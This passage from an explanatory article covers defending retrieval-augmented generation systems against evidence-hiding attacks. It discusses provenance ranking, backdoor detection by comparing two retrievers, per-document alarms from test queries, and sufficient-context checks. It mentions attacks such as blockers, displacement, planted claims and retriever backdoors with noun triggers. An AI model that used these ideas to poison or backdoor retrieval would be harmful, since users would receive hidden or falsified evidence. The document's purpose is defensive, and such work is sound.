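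Provenance checks, which record who wrote a text and where it came from, are better suited to blockers and displacement. Tran and colleagues mention RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the retrieval score, making it harder for an unknown account to outrank a fire department. But some evidence exists only in low-authority sources, such as customer complaints, and the same rule would lower that evidence's ranking even without an attack.

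Ordinary accuracy tests, and even some backdoor detectors, could miss a tampered retriever like those built by Xu and colleagues. It would be more informative to run a second retriever from an unrelated source on a sample of real queries and compare the results. A backdoor in the first retriever should not affect the second, so queries for which the two return very different results are worth investigating.

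### Monitoring with test queries

An operator can also keep a list of questions whose correct documents are known, and run those questions after every update. This doesn't require knowing how an attack works, and it would catch both demotion and displacement of those documents.

Average recall, however, is a poor alarm for the loss of a single document. With 200 test queries and one right document for each, hiding one document lowers the average by half a percentage point. With four right documents per query, the drop would be an eighth of a point. Ordinary updates could easily hide a change of that size, since one document may return to the top-k while another drops out. The operator therefore needs an alarm for each document.

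Recording scores as well as ranks helps identify the cause, because a dense retriever's score for a given query depends only on the document's text and the embedding model.

| Score of the expected document | Rank | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | None | Someone deleted the document, or a filter excluded it |
| Lower | Lower | An edit to the document |
| Unchanged | Lower | New or edited documents that score higher |
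| Unchanged | Unchanged, but the answer is gone | A blocker, or a change to the model or prompt |

If the scores of many unedited documents change at once, the operator has probably changed the embedding model.

The main weakness is coverage, since 200 test queries that each check one document cover only 0.4% of a 50,000-document collection. A language model could write a question for every document, which would cover the rest, and checking only the retrieval takes little compute because no model has to write an answer. Even then, a test question may be worded differently from the user's.

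A retriever backdoor is harder to catch this way. The trigger noun that Xu and colleagues used occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, so a set of 200 similar test queries would contain it 1.6 times on average, and about 20% of such sets would not contain it at all. A company's name would probably occur less often, unless the operator deliberately includes names in the test queries.

### Checking whether the context is sufficient

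Test queries can't cover everything users ask, but a check on each live query can at least detect that an answer is missing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, so the definition can be applied without knowing the right answer. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 difficult cases as human annotators had.

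The check is useful because models don't reliably detect missing evidence. Joren and colleagues found that when the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. They also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases, partly by drawing on their training. Hiding a document may therefore do little damage if it covers a famous event, but more if it covers something a model is unlikely to have learned in training, such as an inspection at a small hotel.

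But an alarm doesn't show why the evidence is missing. The context looks the same whether nobody wrote the document, the retriever ranked it poorly, or an attacker hid it. Insufficient contexts are also common without an attack. The check classified 55.4% of contexts as insufficient on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 queries lack sufficient context for ordinary reasons and one more lacks it because of an attack. A check that is 93% accurate on both sufficient and insufficient contexts would raise about 330 alarms. About 49 of these would be false, and at most one would result from the attack.

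Some attacks would not raise an alarm, because the definition of sufficient context allows the supported answer to be wrong. A planted claim that the Lindenhof passed its inspection, for example, makes the context sufficient. A blocker that invents a dispute could set off the alarm even though the inspection report is in the prompt, because contradictory or inconclusive information can make a context insufficient.

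The alarm is most useful as a reason to search again in another way, for example with BM25, with a second embedding model or through earlier versions of edited pages. If one of these searches finds a document that answers the question, the operator can compare its score and revision history with the test-query records to find out why the first search missed it. If they all fail, the user still doesn't know whether the evidence exists.
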